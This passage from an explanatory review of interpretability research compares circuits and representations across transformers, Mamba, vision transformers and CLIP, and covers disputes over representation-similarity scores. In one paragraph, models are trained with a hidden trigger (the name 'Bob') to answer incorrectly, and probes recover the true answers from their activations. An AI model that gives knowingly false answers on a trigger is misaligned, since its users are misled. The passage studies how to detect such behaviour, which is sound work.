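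A similar dispute arose over modular addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms. A "clock" network multiplies cosines and sines to obtain the angle for a + b. A "pizza" network averages the two points on the circle. If their angles are x and y, the first coordinate of the sum is

cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) · cos((x + y)/2),

and the second is the same with sines in place of cos x, cos y and the last factor. The result lies along the average angle, but it shrinks to nothing when the two points are opposite each other. Which algorithm a network learned seemed to depend on its attention and training settings, which made this a prominent counterexample to universality.

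Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined trained networks from the original study. For one frequency in the supposed clock network, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the units' values before ReLU. The points formed a filled disc, as they did in the pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. They found a different shape, a doughnut in four dimensions, in a network without attention that received the vectors for a and b side by side instead of added together.

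McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already proposed one description for all these networks, in which each frequency favours some candidates and the answer is the one they all favour. In the table above, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6, so 2 is the only candidate that both favour. This method is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers.

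The evidence from group composition therefore supports the claim that networks share an algorithm, but not that they share the parts that carry it out. Agreement at this level can mean little, because a vague enough description fits any network that solves the task. McCracken and colleagues give a more specific description, which predicts that the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of n in networks that have several layers or learn their own input vectors. Their trained networks followed this pattern. The disputes mostly concern how the hidden units produce the scores, and they have not overturned the formula for the scores.

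### How Mamba carries information along a text

Language models are a harder test, because nobody knows in advance which algorithm the task requires. Mamba is useful here because it predicts the next token, as GPT does, but has no attention. A transformer keeps vectors for every earlier token and lets later tokens look back at them. A Mamba layer instead summarises the text so far in a state of fixed size, which it updates at each token:

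new state = F(c) · old state + G(c),

where c is the layer's input at the current token, F(c) determines how much of each number in the old state to keep, and G(c) is what to write. A network that updates a state in this way is called a state-space model. In Mamba, F and G depend on the token. At an unimportant word, F can be close to 1 and G close to 0, so the state passes through almost unchanged. At a more important one, the layer can overwrite part of the state.

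Information has a second, shorter route. Before the state update, a small convolution mixes each token's vector with those of the previous three tokens. The layer then adds its output to a residual stream, as a transformer layer does.

### Matching features between language models

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with a 160-million-parameter Pythia transformer. Both models had been trained on the same text collection and used the same tokens. Because Mamba has no close counterpart to a transformer's MLP units, they trained SAEs on the residual stream after each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24, with 24,576 features per SAE. They then ran a million tokens through both models and recorded each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any Mamba feature at any layer.

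The average was 0.74. This means little by itself because each feature's score is the best among nearly 590,000 candidates, so Wang and colleagues measured two upper reference points. A second Pythia model with a different random seed gave 0.76, and a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia model gave 0.81. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average by only about 0.02 more than changing the seed did. Results for RWKV were slightly lower than for Mamba. Individual units showed almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba.

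The closest matches are mostly between simple features, though. More than 30% of Pythia features had a match with a correlation above 0.95, and those with correlations near 1 typically responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Both models receive these tokens as input, so such matches are weak evidence that they compute anything in the same way. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and most features with correlations below 0.2 had no clear meaning. Comparing Pythia with an untrained model would help show how many matches come from the text alone.

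The matched features appeared in roughly the same order in both models. A feature in layer 3 of Pythia's 12 usually matched one around layer 6 of Mamba's 24. The proportions were not exact, because Mamba's first five layers mainly matched Pythia's first two.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether transformers also arrange their features in similar ways. They paired SAE features from two models by how strongly their activity correlated, then compared the features' directions using two scores that ignore rotation. SVCCA measures how well weighted combinations of one model's dimensions can be made to correlate with weighted combinations of the other's. RSA measures whether pairs of features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other.

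Similarity was highest between middle layers. SVCCA between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was much lower at 0.195, but random pairings scored almost zero. The models seem to share broad dimensions of variation more than the exact distances between features.

These scores describe a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues dropped features for punctuation and similar tokens, kept only pairs that shared a keyword among their five most activating tokens, and removed features that matched several others. About 20% of pairs typically remained. Scores also varied between groups of related features. Features for emotions scored 0.83 between two Pythia models, compared with 0.15 after shuffling the pairs, while features for countries did not score clearly higher than shuffled pairs between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B.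 All the models were transformers, and most comparisons were between models from the same family.

Individual features could match closely without being arranged similarly. In some cases, the paired features had an average correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03. Neither score uses the weights between layers, so even a perfect match would not show whether the circuits were the same.

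### The induction circuit in a transformer and in Mamba

An induction circuit continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. After "Ada Byron wrote to Ada", it predicts "Byron". A transformer needs two attention heads in different layers for this:

1. At "Byron", a previous-token head looks back one position and records that the preceding token was "Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer searches for a position that followed an earlier "Ada", and finds "Byron".
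3. The induction head copies "Byron" to the current position and raises its score as the next token.

Wang and colleagues traced how Mamba does the same thing, using sequences of the form A B … A. They ran each sequence twice, once unchanged and once with B replaced by another token. They then copied one activation at a time from the altered run into the original run and measured how far the score for B fell. Replacing the state in layer 17, just before the second A, lowered the score by 8 to 10 points. Layer 20 had a smaller effect, and most other layers had very little.

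They then looked for where the information entered that state. Replacing layer 17's input at the token after B lowered the score by 9 to 17 points, while replacing it at other positions had almost no effect. Further tests showed that the convolution had brought A and B together at that token. In the example, Mamba stores the pair "Ada Byron" in its state while processing "wrote". When "Ada" appears again, layer 17 uses the state to retrieve "Byron".

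The convolution therefore does the job of the previous-token head, and the state does that of the induction head. Mamba performs both steps in one layer, while a transformer needs two layers. Mamba also stores the pair one token later than a transformer does. The architecture does not require this delay, since the convolution could combine the two tokens at "Byron". Wang and colleagues saw the same delay in a task about who gave something to whom, and could not explain it.

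*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) describes further tests on recalling pairs from a text. Mamba nearly matched transformers and used induction, but it did so through its convolution rather than its state-space part. When the researchers removed Mamba's short convolutions on a second, hierarchical recall task, it learned a form of induction more like attention, so the same architecture can learn the algorithm with different parts. H3 and Hyena, two other attention-free models, failed the original task. Based, a state-space model, fully succeeded at that task and also learned induction. The remaining state-space models, apart from Mamba, seemed to form the pairs only at the last position, in a single layer, so training on the same task is evidently not enough to make every architecture learn induction.

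The evidence suggests that Mamba and transformers use the same algorithm, with different parts and a slightly different layout. This evidence comes from one kind of circuit, which Wang and colleagues compared by inspection, without calculating a similarity score.

### Transformer tools on recurrent models

Several interpretability tools work on Mamba and RWKV without needing their circuits to match a transformer's, because the tools need only a residual stream. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three of these tools, including steering. To steer a model, they averaged the difference between its activations on answers that showed a behaviour and answers that did not, then added this average to its activations while it ran. Steering worked best at the middle layers in every model. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour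 was about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size with the same pretraining data. In both models, steering had little or no effect on some behaviours, such as flattery.

Recurrent models can also be steered through their state. Paulo and colleagues added a vector for French to RWKV's state just before it answered, which made it write its story in French. In Mamba and RWKV, steering both the state and the residual stream had only slightly more effect than steering one of them.

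In Mamba's early layers, the logit lens mostly returned the input token, because this version of Mamba uses one matrix for both input and output, as GPT-2 does. The tuned lens, which trains a small correction for each layer before applying the output layer, gave better predictions than the logit lens at every layer of Mamba and RWKV, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

The third tool Paulo and colleagues used was linear probes. They trained models to answer incorrectly whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". Probes trained only on prompts about "Alice" could still recover the correct answers from Mamba's activations when Mamba answered incorrectly, much as they could in BTLM.

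Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), whose work Wang and colleagues cite, located and edited facts in Mamba with methods developed for GPT. Successful editing is weak evidence about how a model retrieves a fact, in Mamba as in transformers, so it would not establish that the two share a circuit.

### Comparing two numbers

Even transformers with nearly the same architecture may not share circuits. Comparing numbers is a good test because the task is simple and researchers can change one number at a time. A well-known circuit in GPT-2 small completes dates. For a war that began in 1732 and ended in "17", for example, the next two digits should be above 32. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), attention heads carry the starting year to the last position. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 then raise the scores of later years and lower the rest.

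*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) gives a more detailed algorithm for deciding which of two numbers is larger. Attention copies the first number to the second number's position, where the residual stream comes to contain

v₁ · f₁(first number) + v₂ · f₂(second number),

with v₁ and v₂ as separate directions. Each MLP unit compares the numbers only within a certain range, and later units combine these local comparisons into one answer. The same approach extends to three numbers. In outline this resembles the GPT-2 circuit, because attention brings the numbers together and MLPs compare them.

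*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) examined models from several families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Models in the Qwen family had highly consistent circuits across sizes, in which a few attention heads wrote the signal the model needed to make its comparison. In the other families, the relevant information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour does not imply a shared mechanism.

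Models within the Qwen family appear to share both parts and layout, while models from different families share neither. It is less certain whether the families use different algorithms. Clock and pizza networks also looked like different mechanisms until researchers examined groups of units together, and signals spread over many components could still carry out the same steps. The reason the Qwen models are alike is unclear, because models in one family usually have similar training data and split numbers into tokens in the same way. Training two models of the same design on different data, or with different ways of splitting numbers, would help to separate these causes.

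## Vision transformers and the limits of reading hidden states through the output layer

Like language models, vision transformers have a residual stream, so researchers have tried the logit lens on them too. It works well on some of these networks and gives nearly opposite results on others with the same architecture and similar accuracy.

### Patches and the class token

A vision transformer splits an image into square patches and uses them as tokens. In the name ViT-B/16, B stands for the Base size and 16 for the width of each patch in pixels. ViT-B/16 divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 14 × 14 = 196 patches, while ViT-B/32 divides it into 49. Each ViT-B/16 patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network multiplies these by a learned matrix to produce the patch's first vector, then adds another learned vector for the patch's position. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that,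 before training, the position vectors contain no information about which patches are neighbours.

The extra token that the label comes from is called the class token. Like BERT's CLS token, it starts out the same for every input. After the last layer, the classification head turns this token's vector into a score for each label c:

score(c) = w_c · h_class,

where w_c is the head's row of weights for that label. The head does not use the patch vectors from the last layer.

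### How the layers differ from a convolutional network's

An early convolutional unit receives input from only a small area of the image, whereas attention can connect any two patches from the first layer onwards. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared vision transformers with ResNets, mostly using models trained on about 300 million images. In the transformers' lowest layers, some attention heads focused on nearby patches and others on the whole image. In the highest layers, all the heads attended across the whole image. Large transformers trained only on ImageNet did not learn to attend locally in the early layers, and they were much less accurate. Local processing, which convolution imposes, therefore seems useful enough for a transformer to learn when it has enough data.

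Raghu and colleagues also compared layers using CKA, a score for how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. The lower half of the ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer, and the upper half resembled roughly the next third. The transformer's last layers had no close counterpart in the ResNet, probably because they mainly work on the class token.

Early and late layers were much more alike in a vision transformer than in a ResNet, largely because of the transformer's residual connections. In transformers trained without these connections in one block, the layers before that block had little in common with those after it. Performance fell by 4% when the block was in the middle.

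The patch vectors also retain information about position. In the final layer, the vector for a patch away from the edges was still most similar to the part of the image it came from. This match was much weaker in ResNets and in a vision transformer trained to classify from the average of its patch vectors instead of from a class token. How a network produces its label during training therefore affects what its patch vectors contain.

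### Applying the head to patches

A patch vector has the same width as the class token's vector, so the head can score it without further training. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig did this for seven kinds of vision transformer in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023). In the last layer, the correct label ranked first for 60.7% of patches in ViT-B/32 and 67.0% in ViT-B/16. The correct label also tended to rise in the ranking from layer to layer, much as the next token does in GPT-2.

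The method is attractive because it takes little compute and produces a map. Each patch gets a score for a label such as "elephant", and the scores suggest where the network represents that object. Even in these results, though, a high score did not always mean that the patch showed the object. In ViT-B/32, the correct label came first for 71.9% of patches on the object and 56.2% of those in the background. When Vilas and colleagues stopped patches from attending to one another, the share across all patches fell from 60.7% to 0.12%. Almost all the class information that the head could read from a patch therefore depended on other patches.

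A more basic problem is that training does not directly push a vision transformer's patch vectors to produce sensible scores when the head is applied to them. During training, a GPT-style model applies its output layer at every position, so every final vector has to work with that layer. A vision transformer usually applies its head only to the class token. Vilas and colleagues recognised this problem and treated it as something to test. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) applies the head only to the class token for this reason. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) also restricts the method to the class token.

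### Maps that highlight the background

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested patch reading on dozens of trained models. They used PartImageNet++, a collection of photographs with outlines of the objects. For a classifier, a patch's score S is the one the head gives it for the correct label. For a caption-trained model such as CLIP, S is the cosine similarity between the patch's vector and the vector for a caption such as "a photo of an elephant". For each image, the researchers calculated

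S_obj = average score of the patches on the object,

S_bg = average score of all the other patches.

They then counted how often the object scored higher:

A = (number of images with S_obj > S_bg) / (number of images).

They called a model aligned if A was at least two thirds, inverted if it was below one third, and unexplainable otherwise. The table shows some of the results, with the classifiers' accuracy on the same photographs.

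| Model | Training | A | Category | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | labels | 98.4% | aligned | 91.2% |
| ViT-S/16 | ImageNet labels only | 98.4% | aligned | 89.7% |
| DeiT-B/16 | ImageNet labels only | 92.2% | aligned | 95.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | no labels; head added later | 63.5% | unexplainable | 92.6% |
| ViT-B/16 (SAM) | ImageNet labels only | 6.4% | inverted | 92.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | ImageNet labels only | 1.4% | inverted | 90.6% |
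| CLIP-B/16 | captions | 2.0% | inverted | – |

Of the 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, two were unexplainable and four were inverted. All of the roughly 40 caption-trained models were inverted. The plain ViTs that Vilas and colleagues examined were of kinds that turned out to be aligned, so their sample did not reveal the inversion.

DeiT is a family of vision transformers with its own training recipe. DeiT-S/16 and the ViT-S/16 in the table have the same size and patch width, were trained on the same dataset and are about equally accurate, but the object scored higher in 98.4% of images for one model and 1.4% for the other. Size can matter too, since the larger DeiT-B/16 was aligned. Training with SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation), which looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, also produced inverted models.

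For most models, Schaffer and colleagues read the second-to-last layer. The last layer's patch vectors cannot affect the label, so training does not shape them directly. Reading the last layer instead did not change the category of any of these models.

A does not measure the size of the difference between object and background. A middling value can also hide two groups of images that behave differently. In the last layer of DINOv2-L/14, images of animals leaned towards the unexplainable category, while other images were aligned. One layer earlier, the animals were inverted and the other images were unexplainable. Scores in the "unexplainable" category may therefore still contain a pattern.

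### Possible causes

Inverted maps had already appeared in CLIP. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attributed them to attention between unrelated regions and treated them as a flaw to fix. A related explanation is that the network stores information in background patches. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) argues that vision transformers use irrelevant background patches as a shortcut to represent the whole image. A common remedy is to add registers, extra tokens where the network can store such information instead, but *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) notes that they may not be enough in larger models.

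This kind of storage could raise background scores, but it does not explain which models are inverted. Most of the ordinary classifiers have no registers yet are strongly aligned. Adding registers raised A from 94.4% to 97.9% in the Base version of DINOv2 but lowered it from 63.5% to 41.1% in the Large version. When Schaffer and colleagues measured only the angle between each patch vector and the label's weights, the four inverted classifiers stayed inverted, which ruled out an effect of vector length.

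Another possible cause of the inversion was CLIP's training objective. Its softmax compares each image with every caption in the batch, so the score of one pair affects all the others. SigLIP instead uses a sigmoid loss, which scores each pair separately. Existing SigLIP image encoders have no class token, so Schaffer and colleagues trained one with a class token, using the ViT-B/32 design and 400 million image–caption pairs. This encoder was still inverted, with an A of 22.5%.

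Inversion therefore does not require the softmax, though the softmax may strengthen it. A softmax-trained model of the same design, trained on the same dataset for about as long, had an A of only 5.7%. SigLIP still rewards matching pairs and penalises mismatched ones, so the test does not rule out caption matching in general as a cause. Across 29 caption-trained models of different sizes, A ranged from 2.0% to 13.8% and tended to fall with larger datasets or longer training.

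### Controlled experiments on synthetic images

The background of a photograph can be evidence for its label, as snow is for a ski resort. Schaffer and colleagues removed this complication by placing an 8 × 8 object at a random position in a 20 × 20 image of unrelated noise, so that only the object indicated the class. They trained small 12-layer vision transformers on two tasks: choosing a class, and matching an image to a paired vector that stood in for a caption.

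The most important setting was how strongly the object varied relative to the background:

ratio = √(average variance of the object's values / average variance of the background's values).

| Ratio | Classifiers | Matching models |
|---|---|---|
| well below 1 | mostly aligned | mostly inverted |
| about 1 | mostly unexplainable | mostly aligned |
| well above 1 | mostly inverted | mostly inverted |

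Either objective could therefore produce aligned or inverted models, depending on the data. The random seed also mattered. In one setting of the matching task, three runs that differed only in their seed each ended in a different one of the three categories. Models trained on the same task performed about equally well, so the inverted ones were not failures.

These 198 classifiers and 232 matching models were tiny, with 24 numbers per token. It is also unclear where photographs would fall on the ratio scale, so the trends do not explain why CLIP is inverted.

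### One optimal classifier with many readings

Schaffer and colleagues proved, using a single-layer transformer, that even the best possible classifier need not have readable patches.

The image is a row of N numbers, z₁ to z_N. One of them is an object of class i, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i. The rest are background, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The evidence for class i at position n is

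e_i(n) = exp( z_n²/(2σ²) − (z_n − μ_i)²/(2σ_i²) ).

Up to a constant factor, this is how many times more likely the value z_n would be for an object of class i than for background. The object could be anywhere, so the best classifier adds up the evidence from all positions:

v_i = e_i(1) + … + e_i(N), score(i) = log v_i + β_i,

where β_i is a constant that depends on σ_i and on how common the class is. Softmax then turns the scores into the exact probabilities of the classes.

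The transformer computes these scores as follows:

1. Each patch vector consists of a 1 followed by the patch's evidence for every class. The class token is a 1 followed by zeros.
2. Attention gives all tokens equal weight and adds α · v_i to the class-i coordinate of each one, where α is a number set by the attention weights. The class token now holds α · v_i, and patch n holds e_i(n) + α · v_i.
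3. The head divides by α, takes the logarithm and adds β_i.

The results are

class token: log v_i + β_i,

patch n: log(v_i + e_i(n)/α) + β_i.

Unlike the class token's score, the patch scores depend on α. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the object's patch has evidence 6 for the correct class, two background patches have evidence 1 each, and β_i is 0. Then v_i = 8.

| α | Object patch | Each background patch | Class token |
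|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | log 14 = 2.64 | log 9 = 2.20 | log 8 = 2.08 |
| −1 | log 2 = 0.69 | log 7 = 1.95 | log 8 = 2.08 |
| 100 | log 8.06 = 2.09 | log 8.01 = 2.08 | log 8 = 2.08 |

The first network is aligned, the second is inverted, and the third gives almost no contrast. All three classify every image identically, as does any network with α above 0 or α of −1 or below, so infinitely many settings of the weights implement the optimal rule. (Between −1 and 0, the head might have to take the logarithm of a negative number.) On average, the object scores higher than the background for positive α and lower for α of −1 or below. Individual images can be exceptions because noise sometimes looks like an object. The loss depends only on the class token, so differences in loss cannot steer training towards one of these networks over another.

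The toy network's head contains a logarithm, whereas a normal head is linear. Schaffer and colleagues show that removing the logarithm preserves the chosen class and all three categories, but makes the probabilities inexact. The network also needs at least one more number per token than there are classes. ViT-B/16 has 768 numbers per token for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it could not use this exact scheme. The proof shows that equally good networks can differ in this way, but not which of them training will produce.

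### What the head misses

The toy network also shows that information can be present even when a reading fails. When α is −1, the class coordinate is 6 − 8 = −2 for the object and 1 − 8 = −7 for the background. The object still has the higher value, and the map is inverted only because the head divides by a negative number. When α is 100, the values are 806 and 801. They still differ by 5, but the logarithm makes the difference look tiny. Comparing the raw coordinates of patches within an image would find the strongest evidence in all three networks.

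Something similar may be true of CLIP-B/16. Its object patches score higher in only 2.0% of images, so reversing the map would give the object the higher score in nearly all the others. This makes CLIP-B/16 about as consistent as ViT-B/16, although the two fall into opposite categories. Someone who checks whether a model's maps score objects higher or lower could still use them to locate objects, though the scores would not have their usual meaning.

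Schaffer and colleagues tested only reading methods that use no training or gradients, so their results do not show that linear probes or SAEs fail on the same models. Vilas and colleagues found that in some inner layers of ViT-B/32, probes often identified the class more accurately than the head did, but a patch's probe score did not reliably predict how much the network's decision depended on that patch.

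Results from other models also show how much the choice of reading method matters. In language models that take in images, the method in *LatentLens* (2026) found more interpretable image tokens than the logit lens at every layer, whereas the tuned lens brought no improvement. A classifier's head is also limited to its class labels. ImageNet has no label for a curve or the left side of an object, so the head cannot identify such features even where the network represents them clearly. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limit by using a diffusion model to turn internal representations into pictures.

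### Reading vision transformers with sparse autoencoders

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a way to interpret features without using the head. The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of a label-trained ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP. They labelled about 6,600 features by hand, using the images and patches that activated each one most.

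In the ViT, the features progressed from colours and lines in early layers to object parts and whole objects in later ones, broadly as in InceptionV1. The patch grid affected some early features. A detector for L-shaped corners, for example, responded only when the corner lay within a single patch. One later-layer feature responded to the foreheads of many different animals. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and some seemed to represent things such as the gap between two objects.

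Sixteen people without experience in the field rated SAE features as easier to interpret than individual neurons at every layer. The neurons in this comparison were coordinates of the residual stream, so the result is weak evidence against Cammarata's claim about units in MLPs.

To find circuits, the researchers estimated how much each feature influenced features in the next layer and, through them, the score for a label. They kept the most influential features and measured what share of the label's score these reproduced on their own. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the share was 94.1% for the ViT, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP, compared with 27–30% for circuits of randomly chosen features. The method worked fairly well on CLIP even though CLIP's patch maps are inverted. This does not contradict Schaffer and colleagues, because the method averages each feature over all patches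 and so does not test whether object features are active on the object.

In one circuit, the ViT recognised a Granny Smith apple by combining features for green with features for round shapes and round fruit. A feature specific to Granny Smiths appeared in layer 9. In another circuit, the network relied on a misleading cue, using graffiti as evidence for freight cars. The researchers removed one such misleading feature for each of seven labels. The network then got better at distinguishing images of the real object from images that contained only the misleading cue, and its score on this test rose from 0.854 to 0.904. Overall accuracy barely changed (84.9% to 84.8%), which suggests that the features had the specific role that the circuits implied.

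The ViT also had curve detectors that together covered all orientations. The circuit for one of them began with colour contrasts, which fed line detectors, then a simpler curve detector and finally the full one. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in much the same order. This is some of the best evidence that a convolutional network and a transformer can share part of a circuit, but it concerns only the order of the features. In InceptionV1, researchers could read the arrangement of lines along an arc directly from the weights. The replacement model skips the attention and MLP layers that connect one set of features to the next, so the transformer may combine its lines into curves differently.

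## How similar the representations of many models are

To compare hundreds of networks, researchers usually give them all the same inputs and calculate how similarly each pair arranges those inputs. Matching individual features, such as the curve detectors of InceptionV1 and those of a vision transformer, is impractical for that many networks. The similarity scores are the main evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but in 2026 several groups disputed what they mean.

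### The hypothesis and its proposed causes

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they differ in architecture, objective, training data and kind of input. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's view that people perceive only shadows of a more fundamental reality. A photograph of a dog and a sentence describing it would be two such shadows, and a vision model and a language model could each recover the structure behind them.

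In their main test, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to a vision model and the images' captions to a language model. They then checked whether images that were close together in the vision model had captions that were close together in the language model. Agreement was higher for more capable language models, even when the vision model had never been trained on text.

Huh and colleagues suggested three causes:

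- **Task generality.** Each task a network has to perform rules out some representations, so a network that performs many tasks has fewer to choose from.
- **Capacity.** If there is one best representation for a range of objectives, larger networks can get closer to it, and therefore closer to one another.
- **Simplicity bias.** Deep networks tend to find simple solutions among those that fit the data, and this tendency may strengthen with size.

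### Two measures of similarity

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares how two networks arrange all the inputs relative to one another. Subtract each network's average vector from its vectors. Then let K_ij be the inner product of the vectors for inputs i and j in the first network, and L_ij the same in the second. Linear CKA is

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √( Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij² ),

where each sum runs over all i and j, including i = j. This is the cosine similarity between two tables of inner products. It ranges from 0 to 1, does not change if one network's space is rotated, and works for networks of different widths.

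Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, or mKNN, considers only which inputs are closest together. Let N_A(i) be the k nearest neighbours of input i in network A, and N_B(i) those in network B. With n inputs,

mKNN = (1/n) Σ_i |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

which is the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common.

An invented example shows how far the two measures can differ. Suppose two networks each represent six photographs by a single number.

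| Network | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

With k = 1, mKNN is 1, because each photograph's nearest neighbour is always the other photograph of the same thing. CKA is only 0.25, because the networks differ in whether dogs or cars are closer to cats. With larger groups, CKA can be high and mKNN low if two networks arrange the groups similarly but arrange the members within each group differently.

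### Scores for unrelated networks

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that two networks with nothing in common can score well above zero on a similarity measure. For CKA, the score expected by chance depends on width, the number of values in each vector.

To see why, suppose two unrelated networks of width d fill their vectors with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1. The inner product of an input's vector with itself is then about d. For two different inputs it is only about √d in size, and is as likely to be negative as positive. In the numerator of CKA, the n entries with i = j contribute about n·d², while the others mostly cancel out. Each sum of squares in the denominator is about n·d² + n²·d. The score is therefore roughly

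n·d² / (n·d² + n²·d) = d / (d + n).

With 1,024 inputs, the centered kernel alignment (CKA) between two networks with unrelated representations is 0.43 at width 768 and 0.80 at width 4,096. The networks appear similar mainly because CKA counts each input's similarity to itself, which is high in both. The same effect inflates real similarities. With a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as width grows, even if the true value is much lower.

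Chance has far less effect on mKNN. If two networks are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being among its k nearest in the other, where n is the number of inputs. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the expected score is 10/1023, or about 0.01, regardless of the networks' width.

The figure of 0.80 is close to a worst case, because real activations usually vary mostly along a few directions. The chance score for networks A and B is √(r_A · r_B)/(n − 1), where r_A and r_B are the effective numbers of directions along which their activations vary. If both numbers are about 50, the chance score is only about 0.05, however wide the networks are.

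Depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two networks should match, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 12-layer network and a 32-layer network have 384 layer pairs to compare, and the more pairs there are, the higher the best score is likely to be by chance.

### Calibrating the scores

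Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They randomly reassign one network's vectors to different inputs, which destroys any real correspondence but leaves the vectors themselves unchanged, and calculate the score again. After many shuffles, they take as a threshold τ the value that about 95% of the scores do not exceed. The calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ,

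where s is the original score. When s is the maximum over layer pairs, they apply each shuffle to all the layers at once and find the maximum again, so that the threshold reflects the search as well.

Suppose CKA is 0.85 with a threshold of 0.81, and mKNN is 0.10 with a threshold of 0.012. Calibration lowers the CKA score to 0.04/0.19, or 0.21, but lowers the mKNN score only to 0.09.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original test on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same number of images and captions. The widest models' vectors had eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. Comparisons of video models with language models gave a similar result, though only for the larger video models.

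On this evidence, Gröger and colleagues proposed replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an Aristotelian one, in which different networks come to place the same inputs near each other but do not converge on the same overall arrangement. They also tested a version of CKA that gives weight only to nearby inputs. It showed no alignment after calibration, so the models had similar neighbours but not similar distances between them.

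The original evidence for the Platonic hypothesis did not rely on CKA, so the correction weakens the hypothesis less than it might seem to. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, point out that Huh and colleagues reported only "a very weak trend" with CKA. A weak trend is compatible with the raw correlation of 0.86, since a small increase can still be very consistent.

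### The choice of layers and preprocessing

Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the calibration itself could have removed the global trend. The threshold for a maximum over layers tends to follow the layer pair with the highest chance score. Those are the layers that vary in the most directions, and they may not be the ones that match best.

For example, suppose a small language model's best CKA with a vision model is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.10, while a larger language model's best is 0.36 and the threshold is 0.25. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.22 to 0.15. If other layers set the 0.25 threshold, it may be too strict for the layers that scored 0.36. It is still a fair test of whether a maximum this high could arise by chance, but it is less suitable for measuring how similarity changes with size.

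Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models and 17 vision transformers. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its maximum CKA with a vision model, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

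The trend survived only in Pythia, where CKA grew faster with size than the threshold did. When Shi and colleagues instead compared layers chosen in advance, either the middle or the last layer of each model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

Their explanation has gaps, though. For LLaMA-1, they also calibrated each layer pair before taking the maximum. They had predicted that the trend would keep its direction, but it reversed to −0.88. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA comparisons include only three model sizes each, too few to establish a trend.

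Another of their results is a problem for both hypotheses. Huh and colleagues had limited extreme activation values before scaling each vector to the same length. With both steps, the trends for BLOOMZ's middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN, after subtracting the average score of shuffled data. With scaling alone, they were −1.00 and −0.92. There are good reasons to limit extreme values, which had caused similar trouble in diffusion transformers. But because the trend reverses without this step, it is weaker evidence of convergence than the calibrated correlations suggest.

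### Larger sets of inputs

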